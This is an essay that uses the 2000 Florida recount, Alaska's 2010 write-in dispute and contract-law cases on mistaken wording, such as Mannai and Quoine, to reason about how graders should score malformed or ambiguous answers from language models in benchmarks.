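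| Dimple | Dented, with no corner loose | No |

Telling these apart was slow. The Los Angeles Times (2000) described Palm Beach officials holding cards up to the light while party observers leaned in and challenged one ruling after another.

### The intent of the voter

The main legal test was in *Canvass of returns* (2000), a section of the Florida Statutes. Officials could not void a vote if the county canvassing board, the local officials responsible for the count, found a "clear indication of the intent of the voter". The next subsection excluded ballots with too many names marked and ballots on which the voter's choice was impossible to determine.

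The statute did not specify which marks gave a clear indication of the voter's intent. A dimple may be a failed punch, or it may come from a voter who rested the stylus on a name and then decided against it. The statute also did not specify whether officials could use the rest of the card as evidence. The sentence about intent was in a paragraph on damaged or defective ballots, so people disagreed about whether it covered an undamaged card that the voter had punched badly.

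In *Gore v. Harris* (2000), the Florida Supreme Court defined a legal vote as one that clearly indicates the voter's intent, and on 8 December it ordered a hand count of the undervotes in every county that hadn't already done one.

Chief Justice Rehnquist argued for strict marking in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bush v. Gore* (2000). Voters received written instructions to check that their choices were "clearly and cleanly punched", with no chips hanging from the back of the card, and each polling place had a working model of the machine. He reasoned that a machine that rejects a badly punched card is working as designed, so there is no counting error to correct. He added that Florida's attorney general, who supported Gore, had conceded that no earlier recount had examined undervotes for intent.

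Other parts of Florida law supported the broader reading. Voters marking paper ballots by hand were supposed to write an X, but a ballot with some other mark still counted if it clearly showed a definite choice. Justice Souter, who dissented in the federal case, thought the Florida court's definition of a legal vote was reasonable, though the court could have chosen a different one.

### One test, several rules

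Each county had to turn the test into a working rule. Palm Beach changed its rule repeatedly during the count, according to the U.S. Supreme Court:

1. It began with the 1990 guideline, which excluded chads that were still completely attached.
2. It switched to counting a vote if any light showed through the chad.
3. It went back to the 1990 guideline.
4. It gave up on having a fixed rule.
5. A court then ordered it to consider dimpled chads.

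Broward County counted ballots more generously than Palm Beach and found almost three times as many new votes, far more than the difference in population could explain. That gap shows that the counties read ballots differently, but not which of them read correctly. In Miami-Dade, an observer testified that the three members of a single canvassing board each used a different standard.

Much of the trouble came from dimpled ballots. The Miami Herald reported during the count that Palm Beach was accepting a dimple only if the card showed a pattern of them, while Miami-Dade was using a broader rule and accepting five times as many previously uncounted ballots. According to the paper's analysis, the narrow rule was helping Bush and the broad rule Gore.

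The counties also differed in how many unclear ballots they examined. Miami-Dade expected to miss the deadline, so it stopped its recount with about 9,000 of its 10,750 undervotes unexamined. The Florida Supreme Court still ordered the state to add the 168 votes that Gore had gained in the finished part, subject to a check of the total.

### *Bush v. Gore*

Bush asked the federal courts to stop the statewide recount. The U.S. Supreme Court suspended it on 9 December and ruled three days later. The majority's unsigned opinion relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, which requires states to treat people equally under the law. Its argument has six steps:

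1. A state doesn't have to let its citizens choose presidential electors. Once it does, every vote must carry equal weight.
2. Equality applies to how officials count votes as well as to who may vote. A state may not value one person's vote over another's through "arbitrary and disparate treatment".
3. The voter's intent is a sound starting principle, but officials need specific standards to apply it equally.
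4. Specific standards were practicable. Someone judging a witness may have no precise rule to follow, but these officials were interpreting marks on pieces of card, and the same kinds of mark kept recurring.
5. Florida had no such standards, and its officials had in fact treated similar ballots differently. Three counties had also recounted all their ballots, including overvotes, while the statewide order covered only undervotes.
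6. The recount therefore violated the Equal Protection Clause.

The majority also criticized the recount because counties had put together counting teams with no training in reading ballots, and observers could not object during the count. Seven of the nine justices saw a constitutional problem. Five held that Florida had no time to fix it by 12 December, the date by which a state had to settle disputes to be sure that Congress would accept its electors. Their ruling ended the recount. Justice Souter would have sent the case back to Florida with instructions to write uniform standards and keep counting.

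Justice Stevens attacked the third step in his dissent. He saw no reason to expect less uniform results from "intent of the voter" than from "beyond a reasonable doubt", which ordinary citizens on juries apply every day. Most states used the intent test or a similar one for recounts. Stevens accepted that counties using different versions of the test could raise serious concerns, but noted that one impartial magistrate would eventually rule on all the objections. He also pointed to a larger inequality that nobody proposed to forbid. Florida let each county choose its own equipment, and 3.92% of ballots in punch-card counties had no valid vote for president, against 1.43% in counties with optical scanners.

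A vague standard is easier to justify for juries than for ballot counters. Every trial has its own evidence, so no list could cover everything that might make a doubt reasonable, but chads fail in only a handful of ways, and officials can decide about each in advance. On equipment, Souter accepted that a county may have good reasons, such as cost, for choosing a less accurate machine, but he could think of no legitimate reason for treating identical marks on identical cards differently. Stevens's better reply was that a single magistrate would rule on objections. One person is more likely than dozens of teams to apply a vague test consistently, but this safeguard depends on observers being able to object.

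The majority limited its ruling to the circumstances of the case. Under its reasoning, a state could count every dimple or none, as long as it wrote the rule down and applied it to everyone.

### Describing 175,000 ballots

Florida's ballots are public records. In 2001 a group of news organisations, including the Associated Press, CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, paid the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago to examine the uncounted ones. In *Democracy Counts*, Keating (2002) describes the project, which he helped to design for the *Post*, and presents his own analysis of the data.

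NORC's reviewers looked at 60,851 undervotes and 113,649 overvotes. They coded the marks on each ballot, such as a dimple or a chad with two loose corners, without deciding whether the ballot contained a vote. A computer then applied different standards to the same descriptions, much as an evaluator can rescore a model's stored responses under several extraction rules.

County officials held up each ballot because reviewers weren't allowed to touch them. Every team had a light box to keep the lighting consistent. NORC tested the reviewers' eyesight and used a questionnaire on political bias to exclude activists. Three reviewers independently described each undervote. NORC switched to one reviewer for overvotes after a trial in three counties, since the marks were usually clear. The news organisations saw no data until collection was complete.

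Agreement between reviewers varies greatly with how it is measured. NORC compared pairs of reviewers on each candidate's position on the card, but Florida's ballot had ten presidential candidates and most positions were blank. If one reviewer saw a vote for Gore and another saw nothing, they still agreed on nine of the ten positions. Keating therefore used only the ballots on which at least one of the three reviewers saw a potential vote for Bush or Gore, and calculated how often the three disagreed about it.

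| Voting system | Agreement on each position | Potential votes in dispute, if a dimple is enough | Potential votes in dispute, if two corners must be loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votomatic punch cards | 95.9% | 36.9% | 43.4% |
| Datavote punch cards, made with a spring-driven punch | 96.5% | 27.4% | 52.6% |
| Optical ballots | 99.1% | 8.1% (any mark for a candidate) | Not applicable |

Across all three systems, the reviewers disagreed on 8,122 of 24,006 potential votes, or about a third. Under a stricter standard, the number of disputed Votomatic cards fell from 7,840 to 875, but the number of undisputed ones fell more sharply, from 13,413 to 1,143, so the share in dispute rose. Evaluators who measure agreement over a whole sample of model responses risk overstating it in the same way, because most responses are easy to read.

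The reviewers' politics also affected what they saw, even after the screening. On Votomatic cards, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see a mark on Bush's chad, and Democrats were slightly more likely to see one on Gore's. When reviewers unknowingly saw the same ballots again later in the day, their descriptions matched their earlier ones 98.3% of the time, so most of the disagreement came from differences between reviewers.

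Keating also tested whether dimples were real attempts to vote. Among valid punch-card votes, 86% of Gore's voters and 83% of Bush's chose the same party for the US Senate. A stray dent next to a presidential candidate would match the Senate vote only by chance. When the presidential mark was only a dimple or a chad with one loose corner, the figures were 82% and 79%. The figures were lower, 77% and 74%, for undervotes with a fully punched chad, which the machine had missed for some other reason. Most dimples were therefore probably attempted votes, though the figures can't show which ones were not.

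### Who would have won

The table shows the winner under different standards and scopes of recount. When three reviewers had described a ballot, Keating accepted a vote if at least two of them saw marks that met the standard.

| Ballots recounted | Standard | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All undervotes and overvotes in the state | Each county's own | Gore | 171 |
| All undervotes and overvotes in the state | Fully punched chads, limited marks on optical ballots | Gore | 115 |
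| All undervotes and overvotes in the state | Any dimple or optical mark | Gore | 107 |
| All undervotes and overvotes in the state | One loose corner or any optical mark | Gore | 60 |
| All ballots in the four counties Gore chose | | Bush | 225 |
| Undervotes in the whole state, as the Florida court ordered | | Bush | 430 |
| The same order, as the counties were carrying it out | | Bush | 493 |
| Certified result | | Bush | 537 |

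The scope of the recount mattered more than the treatment of dimples, which dominated the argument in 2000. Gore won under all four standards when the review included every uncounted ballot, and Bush won every smaller recount. The undervotes gave Bush a net gain of 300 votes under the dimple standard, while the overvotes gave Gore 885. Because nobody yet knew what was on the ballots, both sides had argued against their own interests. Gore's campaign had concentrated on punch-card undervotes, and Bush's lawyers had complained that leaving out the overvotes was unfair.

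The reading rule also includes how many reviewers must agree. Under the dimple standard, Gore led by 107 when at least two of the three reviewers had to see a vote. Requiring all three to agree would have removed the potential votes that exactly two reviewers saw, which favoured Gore by 326, and Bush would have won by about 219. Accepting a vote that only one reviewer saw would have increased Gore's margin to about 329. Keating reasonably chose two out of three, because a unanimity rule lets one reviewer overrule the other two. But the margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the reading, and Keating calls the figures a best approximation of what was on the ballots. They don't predict what a real recount would have found, because canvassing boards discuss ballots and decide together, and the judge in charge of the statewide recount had been considering whether to add the overvotes.

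Most of the recoverable overvotes came from people who had marked a candidate and then written in that candidate's name. Some counties routinely checked for these ballots on election night and counted them, while others never checked. A grader repeats the second group's mistake if it rejects a response for giving several answers that are all the same.

But most overvotes showed no single choice. Palm Beach's "butterfly" ballot printed candidates on two facing pages with one column of holes between them. On that ballot, 8,170 people punched Gore and one of the two candidates next to him, and 1,668 punched Bush and the candidate next to him. Many in the first group probably meant to vote for Gore, and there were enough of them to reverse the result many times over. The review counted none of these votes for any candidate, because a card with two clean holes doesn't show which one was the mistake.

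### A warning before the ballot goes in

A recount could have recovered votes from 3,729 of the 113,649 overvotes, or 3%. In *The Wrong Man is President!*, Mebane estimated in 2004 that more than 50,000 overvotes were meant for Bush or Gore. He blamed the loss of these votes mainly on Florida's failure to warn voters who had made too many marks and let them try again. Some counties already had polling-place scanners that did this. Mebane calculated that Gore would have won by more than 30,000 votes if every county had used them.

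In counties where scanners checked optical ballots at the polling place, 2.7 of every 1,000 ballots were overvotes, compared with 40.2 in counties where officials counted them centrally. Better ballot layouts explain part of that gap, since Keating classed none of the layouts in the counties with checking as defective. But the rate was still 26.0 in the two centrally counted optical counties without layout problems. Checking ballots while voters were still there therefore probably saved far more votes than any method of reading them afterwards could have.

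Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which also dealt with problems in other states (Shanton 2021, *The Help America Vote Act of 2002 (HAVA)*). Under the act's *Voting systems standards*, in the U.S. Code, a voting system must notify voters who pick too many candidates for an office, explain the effect, and let them correct the ballot before casting it. States that use paper ballots, punch cards, central counting or postal votes may rely on voter education and written instructions instead. The same section requires each state to adopt "uniform and nondiscriminatory standards" for what counts as a vote on each kind of equipment. States had until 2006 to comply.

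Florida acted sooner, and by 2002 its statutes prohibited punch-card systems. Under the revised *Manual recounts* section of the Florida Statutes (2001), a recount had to cover both undervotes and overvotes, and a vote counted if there was a clear indication "on the ballot" that the voter had made a definite choice. The older wording about the intent of the voter did not limit the evidence to the ballot.

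The legislature also told the state's election department to write specific rules for each voting system. The rules could not accept only properly marked ballots, which rules out purely strict scoring. They also could not include a vague catch-all for any other mark that seemed clear, which rules out an unguided search for intent. The Florida Statutes' *Manual recounts of overvotes and undervotes* (2025) still contained both limits and required each counting team to include people from at least two parties when possible.

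Florida's current rules are in the Department of State's *Standards for Determining Voter Intent* (2024). A voter should fill in the oval completely. Otherwise, officials check the rest of the ballot card for a consistent habit. Someone who circles a candidate's name in every race has voted in every race, but someone who fills in most ovals and circles one name has usually not made a valid choice in that race. This settles a question that a Florida judge raised in 2000, when boards disagreed about how to treat a dimple on a card whose other holes were cleanly punched.

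Other rules deal with marks that recurred in 2000. Filling in more than half an oval counts as a vote if the voter marked the other races properly. Marking a candidate and writing in the same name is a vote for that candidate, but writing in a different name invalidates the choice. Leaving a candidate blank is never a vote, even if the voter crossed out all the others. If the card has only one race, officials can't check for consistency and can accept only a few kinds of irregular mark. This must exclude some votes whose meaning is obvious, but it makes two teams much more likely to reach the same decision on the same card.

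### Misspelt names in Alaska

Voters can make more kinds of mistakes when writing a name than when filling in an oval. In 2010 Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska ran for re-election as a write-in candidate against Joe Miller, the Republican nominee. To vote for her, people had to fill in an oval and write her name, and thousands misspelt it. Under state law, a write-in vote counted if the oval was filled in and the voter had written the candidate's last name, or the name "as it appears" on the candidate's official declaration. Miller argued that this required perfect spelling.

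In *Miller v. Treadwell* (2010), the Alaska Supreme Court rejected Miller's reading and held that abbreviations, misspellings and other small variations don't invalidate a vote if officials can work out whom the voter intended. The court read the phrase about the declaration as letting candidates use nicknames. It also noted that some Alaskans grew up speaking other languages or have disabilities that affect their writing, and that federal law already protected misspelt votes from soldiers and citizens overseas.

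The counting procedure addressed some of the objections raised in *Bush v. Gore*. Thirty workers in teams of two sorted every ballot into five groups, with observers from both campaigns at the table. The director of the state's elections division alone then judged all the doubtful ballots. The court found that having one person decide avoided the constitutional problems that can arise when reviewers apply a standard differently. Murkowski received 101,088 votes, including 8,159 that were challenged and upheld. The director rejected another 2,016 challenged ballots.

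Alaska was lenient about spelling, but the director didn't count a ballot with Murkowski's name spelt perfectly if the voter had left the oval empty. Under Florida's 2024 standards, writing in the name of a qualified write-in candidate is enough, whether or not the voter marked the oval. Both states were trying to find the voter's choice, but they disagreed about an ordinary kind of ballot. The voter's intention seems clear, so Alaska's rule is hard to defend as a reading of intent, though it is simple to apply.

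Miller had also sued in federal court, arguing in *Miller v. Lieutenant Governor Craig Campbell et al* that *Bush v. Gore* had found the intent standard too vague, and that Alaska had adopted it at the last minute, contrary to its past practice. His first argument overstates the ruling, because the Supreme Court accepted intent as a starting principle. The second is more serious, because a rule that officials settle during the count can favour one side even if they apply it evenly. The state court replied that reading the statute this way was common sense and needed no advance notice. The federal judge found both sides' readings easy to understand and blamed "a poorly drafted state statute", according to the Lincoln Daily News (2010).

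### From ballots to model responses

A grader's evidence for what a model meant has to come from the response itself. On the butterfly ballot, officials could make a good guess about how 8,170 voters as a group had meant to vote, but they had no basis for assigning any one ballot to Gore. In the same way, a model's high score on similar questions is no reason to credit it with an answer that its response doesn't give.

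The same written rule also has to apply to every model. If two models end a response in the same way, they should get the same mark, as Souter thought identical chads should be counted the same way. Jo and colleagues chose the most favourable extraction rule for each Qwen3 model, much as Broward and Palm Beach each set their own standard for counting ballots. Choosing rules this way can show how sensitive scores are to the rule, but it is a poor way to rank models.

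Evaluators also need to set the scoring rule in advance. Palm Beach's repeated changes to its rule would have looked suspicious even if each version had been sensible, and a benchmark looks suspicious if its scoring changes after the results are known.

That rule should state which responses get a second reading. Using a model to read only the responses that pattern matching couldn't parse is like recounting only the undervotes. In Florida, the decision to leave out the overvotes affected who won more than the standard for dimples did.

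Ballots differ from benchmark responses in other ways. A voter has a right to have their vote counted, so an official who throws out a readable ballot wrongs that person. A benchmark response is a measurement, and the model has no right to a mark. Models should be treated alike because their scores otherwise can't be compared. An evaluator, unlike a state counting votes, may drop a faulty question for every model or accept a few wrong rejections rather than pay for a better grader.

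Ballots are also secret, so officials can't ask a voter what they meant once the card is in the box. Any warning about an unclear ballot has to come before then. An evaluator, however, can ask the model the question again.

An election must produce a winner even when the margin is smaller than the error in the count, but an evaluator can report that two models are too close to separate. A ballot also has no correct answer that could bias the person reading it, as a test question does. Florida's reviewers tended to see marks for their own party's candidate, but both parties had reviewers, so their biases could partly offset each other. Model-based readers that favour the correct answer all shift scores in the same direction, so adding more of them won't cancel the error.

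## How contract law treats mistakes in wording

A contract, unlike a ballot, has two sides, and each makes plans based on what the other has written. Courts therefore hold people to what their words would convey to a reasonable person in the other side's position, whatever they privately meant. Lawyers call this the *objective* reading of a contract. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal explained that letting people escape an apparent agreement by pleading a private mistake would cause "intolerable uncertainty". *Construing Contracts with Mistakes in Them*, an article in a maritime law journal, points out that judges can't settle the matter by asking the parties whether they made a mistake. By the time a dispute reaches court, each side stands to gain or lose money depending on the answer.

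The objective reading covers what people agreed to, not why they agreed. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871, a farmer gave a racehorse trainer's manager a sample of oats, and the trainer agreed to buy the rest. The trainer wanted old oats and refused to complete the purchase when he found that these were new. The appeal judges held that the trainer could escape only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought the contract *promised* old oats. It was not enough for the farmer to know that the trainer believed the oats were old, because then the trainer had simply agreed to buy those oats and misjudged them. Someone marking a model's response similarly distinguishes a badly worded right answer from a clearly worded wrong one.

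The rule depends on the other side's being entitled to rely on the words, and most of the exceptions cover situations where it wasn't.

### Two ships called *Peerless*

In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), the buyers agreed to take 125 bales of Indian cotton arriving "ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships called *Peerless* were sailing from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller sent the cotton on the December ship. The buyers said they had meant the October one and refused to pay, and the court sided with them without giving reasons.

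Lawyers have since supplied the reasons. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It isn't legislation, but American courts often follow it. Under § 20, there is no agreement if the two sides attach materially different meanings to their words and neither knows, or has reason to know, what the other means. If only one side has reason to know, the other side's meaning prevails.

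Nothing in the contract favoured either ship, so a reasonable reader could not have chosen between them. A marker faces the same situation when a response supports two answers equally well and so has no intended answer.

### When the other side knew

In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), London merchants offered 30,000 Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when they meant the same price per skin. About three skins make a pound, so the offer was about a third of the intended price. The buyer accepted and sued for the skins. The earlier negotiations and the trade generally had used prices per skin. The judge concluded that the buyer "could not reasonably have supposed" that the offer expressed the sellers' real intention, and the buyer lost.

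Under the Singapore court's test for this exception, the mistake must concern a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side must actually have known of it. The contract is then void, meaning that it never existed. Judges can rarely prove what someone knew, so they infer it from the circumstances, and they treat a person who deliberately avoided finding out as having known. Under a more flexible Singapore rule, a court may also set the contract aside if the other side merely ought to have noticed the mistake but behaved unconscionably. English courts seem to doubt that they have this power.

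The American rule is broader. Under § 153 of the Restatement, a mistaken party can cancel if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or caused it. The mistake must also concern a basic assumption of the contract and make the deal materially worse for the mistaken party, and that party must not bear the risk of the mistake.

A contract can be binding even when one side knew the other had made an error. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), another English case, two companies settled a claim for delay to a ship. Statoil's employee had calculated the sum using the wrong date for the end of unloading, 13 October instead of 24 October. The other side's employee noticed and kept quiet. The settlement was still binding because the date was only part of Statoil's reasoning, not a term of the deal. A model that makes an arithmetic error and then clearly states the result is in Statoil's position.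 The marker can see the error and work out the right answer, but the response still gives the wrong one.

### A misprint that the buyer didn't notice

*Donovan v. RRL Corp.* went further by excusing a mistake that the other side had not noticed. In April 1997 a California car dealer told a local newspaper to replace the 1995 Jaguar in its advertisement with a 1994 model at $25,995. The newspaper changed the price but left the 1995 model in. Brian Donovan, who had seen similar cars elsewhere for $8,000 to $10,000 more, test-drove the car and offered the advertised price. The dealer's staff told him the price was a mistake, and he sued.

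In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), the California Supreme Court held that there was a contract. State law required dealers to sell at the advertised price, so a reasonable reader would take the advertisement as an offer. The trial court had found that Donovan didn't know of the misprint, so a rule like the one in *Hartog* could not help the dealer. The state's highest court nevertheless let the dealer cancel, relying on the other branch of § 153. Where the other side neither knew of the mistake nor caused it, the mistaken party must show four things:

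1. The mistake concerned a basic assumption of the contract.
2. It made the exchange materially worse for the mistaken party.
3. The mistaken party did not bear the risk of the mistake.
4. Enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

The dealer had intended to ask $37,995, so the error was 32% of the intended price. The dealer had paid $35,000 for the car and would have lost more than $9,000 on the sale, while Donovan would have gained a $12,000 windfall.

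The parties argued most about risk. Under § 154 of the Restatement, a party bears the risk of a mistake if the agreement assigns it to them, if they knew their information was limited and went ahead anyway, or if a court finds it reasonable to place the risk on them. The dealer had carelessly failed to check the final proof. But the court held that carelessness alone doesn't rule out relief as long as the party acted in good faith, since otherwise a dealer who overlooked a misprint would have to sell a $75,000 car for $75.

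The court relied on an earlier distinction between clerical errors and errors of judgment. In a 1951 case, a construction company had accidentally left $301,769 out of a bid to the city of Los Angeles. The city's form said that bidders would not be released because of errors, but the judges refused to apply this to a slip in copying figures. A bidder held to a misjudged price gets the deal they intended to make, but a bidder held to a miscopied price does not.

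A marker often wants to draw this distinction but has less evidence to go on. The dealer could show that its advertisements in other newspapers were correct, and the local paper admitted its error in writing. A model's response usually comes with no such records, so a last line that contradicts the working could be either kind of error.

The court cancelled the sale but did not make Donovan buy the car for $37,995, because he had never agreed to that price. The nearest equivalent in marking would be to set the response aside and ask the question again, rather than give credit for the answer the model probably meant.

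### Correcting the document

Courts sometimes rewrite the words of a contract. Section 155 of the Restatement lets a judge correct a document if the two sides had reached an agreement, the document fails to express it, and both were mistaken about the document's contents or effect. American lawyers call this *reformation* and English lawyers call it *rectification*. In *Quoine*, Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge who sat on the Singapore panel, quoted a Canadian example in which two companies agree on a clause about bad weather and the typist leaves it out. It would be a kind of fraud for one company to insist on the typed version. Section 155 makes an exception to protect outsiders, such as someone who has bought rights under the contract in good faith and relied on its wording.

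Reformation requires evidence of an earlier agreement, but English courts can also correct an error just by interpreting the document, as the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, did in *Chartbrook v Persimmon* (2009). Persimmon, a house builder, was to develop land that Chartbrook owned and pay for it under a formula. Part of the price depended on "23.4% of the price achieved" for each flat above a guaranteed minimum, less certain costs. Under ordinary grammar, the formula gave Chartbrook about £4.48 million. Persimmon's reading, which required rearranging the phrase, gave about £0.9 million.

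The Lords unanimously chose Persimmon's reading because the literal one made little commercial sense in the deal as a whole. They required it to be clear both that something had gone wrong with the language and what a reasonable person would have understood the parties to mean. If both are clear, there is no limit on how much a court may reword the contract.

The case also shows how far people can disagree about what is clear. The trial judge and two of the three Court of Appeal judges had preferred the literal reading. An evaluator who tells a model-based reader to correct "obvious" errors can't assume that every reader will find the same ones.

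The Lords also kept the old rule that judges interpreting a contract may look at its background but not at the parties' earlier negotiations, which they may use only for rectification. Evaluators can similarly separate interpreting a response from asking the model again.

### A notice for the wrong day

The case closest to a malformed answer involves a wrong date in a tenant's notice. Mannai Investment rented offices and parking spaces in Jermyn Street, London, from the insurer Eagle Star under two ten-year leases that began on 13 January 1992. Mannai could leave early by giving at least six months' written notice "to expire on the third anniversary of the term commencement date", which was 13 January 1995. After rents fell, it gave notice in June 1994 under the correct clause but wrote that it was ending the leases on 12 January 1995. Eagle Star argued that the notices had no effect because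 they were a day out. If Eagle Star was right, Mannai was bound for another seven years.

The Court of Appeal agreed with the landlord. It followed *Hankey v Clavering* (1942), in which a landlord wrote 21 December instead of 25 December. The judge called the error "obviously a slip" but held the notice invalid, however sure the recipient might be of what the landlord meant. Estates Gazette's report of the Court of Appeal's decision in *Mannai* describes one exception for impossible dates. In an earlier case, a landlord gave notice in September 1974 to end a lease in September 1973. The judge read 1973 as 1975, the year the lease allowed. He added that if the landlord had written 1976, the notice would probably have failed, because a landlord who misunderstood the lease might have meant 1976.

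The House of Lords reversed the Court of Appeal in 1997 by three votes to two. Estates Gazette's *Mannai Investment Co Ltd v Eagle Star Life Assurance Co Ltd* prints all five opinions. Lord Hoffmann's argument for the majority runs as follows:

1. People often make themselves perfectly clear with the wrong words, as Mrs Malaprop does with her allegory.
2. What words mean therefore differs from what a speaker means by them, as Grice also held. The law is concerned with what a reasonable hearer who knows the background would understand.
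3. Anyone receiving this notice would know the lease. They would see that the tenant was relying on the early-exit clause but had named a day on which that clause gave no right to leave.
4. It is too improbable that the tenant wanted to leave on the 12th or not at all. A reasonable landlord would understand that the tenant wanted to leave on the day the clause allowed, the 13th.
5. The tenant had to comply strictly with the clause. But as far as the date was concerned, the clause only required the notice to convey a particular meaning, and the notice did so.

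Lord Hoffmann also described a limit to this reasoning. If the lease had required blue paper, he wrote, it would have been "no good serving a notice on pink paper", however clear the tenant's wishes were. The colour of the paper is a requirement about form, which a clear meaning can't satisfy. So a reader has to decide whether a requirement concerns the notice's meaning or its form before interpreting the notice.

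He made fun of the old rule with a story about concert tickets. Someone buys tickets for Beethoven at the Royal Festival Hall on 13 January and tells the friend who is going too, "I'll see you at the Festival Hall concert on January 12". Under the old rule, a court could correct the date if the hall was empty on the 12th. If there was a Stockhausen concert that night, the court had to conclude that the speaker meant Stockhausen.

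Lord Hoffmann also argued that overruling the old cases would not upset anyone's plans, because nobody plans around another person's slip. The landlord stood to gain only "an adventitious bonus upon which no one could have relied". He accepted that some documents must be read without reference to background facts. Banks that pay sellers on the strength of shipping documents judge them by their wording alone, because otherwise readers who know different background facts might understand the same document differently.

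Lord Goff, dissenting, compared the notice to a key that doesn't fit the lock. In his view, the parties had agreed that only a notice for the right day would end the lease, so it made no difference that the landlord understood the mistake. Tenants could easily guard against such mistakes, and commonly did, by adding words such as "or on the date the lease allows". Lord Jauncey, the other dissenter, doubted that anyone could separate errors that invalidate a notice from errors that don't. Everyone who gives notice under a clause presumably intends to comply with it, so a court could use that intention to cure any error, however large. But a large error could show that the sender had misunderstood the clause.

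Lord Steyn, for the majority, held that a notice with an error is valid only if it leaves a reasonable recipient in no reasonable doubt about how and when it is meant to operate. Later cases have kept to that test, but the results are not always obvious. According to Maitland Chambers' *Eric Garston v Scottish Widows Fund and Life Assurance Society* (1998), a tenant succeeded despite naming 9 July instead of 23 June. In a 2012 case about the Humber Oil Terminal, the court refused to uphold a notice because it could have referred to any number of dates. Lexis+'s *service charge demand invalid without one month’s notice and specified due date* describes a landlord who failed in 2021 because the lease made a month's notice a precondition of payment, and even a clear demand could not make up for failing to give it. The same note concedes that the rulings may look inconsistent on a quick reading,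 so Lord Jauncey's worry had some basis.

I think the majority was right about the lease, because the landlord lost nothing from the mistake. But the judges disagreed mostly about what the clause required, since all five accepted that the tenant had to comply with it.

### Unclear terms and the people who write them

If a term has two reasonable meanings, courts generally prefer the one that is worse for whoever wrote it, because the drafter could have avoided the doubt and may even have left it there on purpose. This rule is called *contra proferentem*, and § 206 of the Restatement adopts it. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes a version of the rule compulsory for consumer contracts.

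Courts sometimes read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but applying this rule doesn't establish what either party meant. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered whether an unclear employment contract let workers bring their claims to private arbitration as a group. A lower court had applied the rule against the employer, which drafted the contract. The Supreme Court reversed because judges use the rule only when they can't determine what the parties intended, so it can't show that the employer had agreed to group claims.

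In a benchmark, the evaluator writes the instructions, so ambiguity in them should count against the evaluator. If a prompt asks for a letter without specifying where to put it, the evaluator has a weak case for rejecting a letter in an unexpected place. If an instruction permits two formats, the evaluator should accept both. The model writes the response, so by the same rule, an unclear response such as "7/9 or 9/7" should count against the model.

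### When programs make the contract

The dispute in *Quoine* was over trades made by software, with no human wording. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and its program placed most of the orders that kept the market going. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which then stopped placing orders for trades between ether and bitcoin. As the remaining orders ran out, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

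By then the best price came from B2C2, a trading company. Its program normally based its prices on other people's orders. With too few orders, it used a default price that its designer had set, 10 bitcoin for one ether. That was about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

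Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The majority reasoned that both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so what mattered was what the programmer of B2C2's software knew. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the price he had built in, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They also counted anything he learned between writing the program and the trades, because otherwise someone could discover a fault and profit by leaving the program running.

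The programmer, Maxime Boonen, chose the price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He didn't think there was a real possibility that anyone would pay it. The majority therefore upheld the trades. They also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract, since the programs had set the price exactly as designed.

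Mance dissented and would have let Quoine undo the trades, because the error was fundamental, nobody had suffered by relying on the trades, and reversing them was easy. When B2C2's staff saw the trades the next morning, they emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", so they knew at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach fits a pattern-matching grader better than it fits a language model. A regular expression is deterministic, and its author's purpose is good evidence of whether a rejection was deliberate or an oversight. An evaluator who learns halfway through testing that the pattern misses boxed answers, and keeps using it, can no longer call those rejections accidental. Most evaluators run language models with some randomness, and the developers did not choose the individual answers, so the developers' intentions don't show what a particular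 response means.

Mance's dissent is relevant to scores that an evaluator has already published. Rescoring the stored responses is easy and usually right when the fault is obvious, as it was on the Open LLM Leaderboard. But readers may already have chosen a model because of its old rank, so the evaluator needs to announce the correction.

### Questions a grader can borrow

*Mannai* and *Chartbrook* suggest asking whether a response contains an obvious error and, if so, whether only one correction is possible. The table applies both questions to the earlier sum, whose correct value is 7/9. As before, the marker doesn't see the reference answer.

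| Response | Is an error obvious? | Does only one correction fit? |
|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{7/9`, with the closing brace missing | Yes | Yes, add the brace |
| "The answer is (A) 7/9", where A is 9/7 and B is 7/9 | Yes | Probably, since a wrong letter is an easier slip than a wrong fraction |
| "The answer is (F)", where the options stop at D | Yes | No, any of the four could replace it |
| "This gives 7/9. The final answer is 9/7." | Yes | No, the slip could be in either sentence |
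| "The answer is 9/7", with no working | No | There is nothing to correct |

The response in the last row has the right digits upside down. A marker who knew the answer might call that a slip, but nothing in the response supports this.

Asking who relied on the literal words usually favours leniency, because an evaluator reading a response loses nothing by accepting a boxed answer. But if another program has to read the output, it can act only on the exact text, so there is good reason to insist on the form, much as there is for a bank checking shipping documents.

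### Where the comparison fails

The landlord in *Mannai* knew the correct date and was entitled to use it to correct the notice. The tenant wanted whatever day the lease allowed, and the date was not a test of the tenant's knowledge. A marker who copied this reasoning could argue that a model's intended answer is always the correct one, so 9/7 must be a slip for 7/9, but would then have to mark every wrong answer right.

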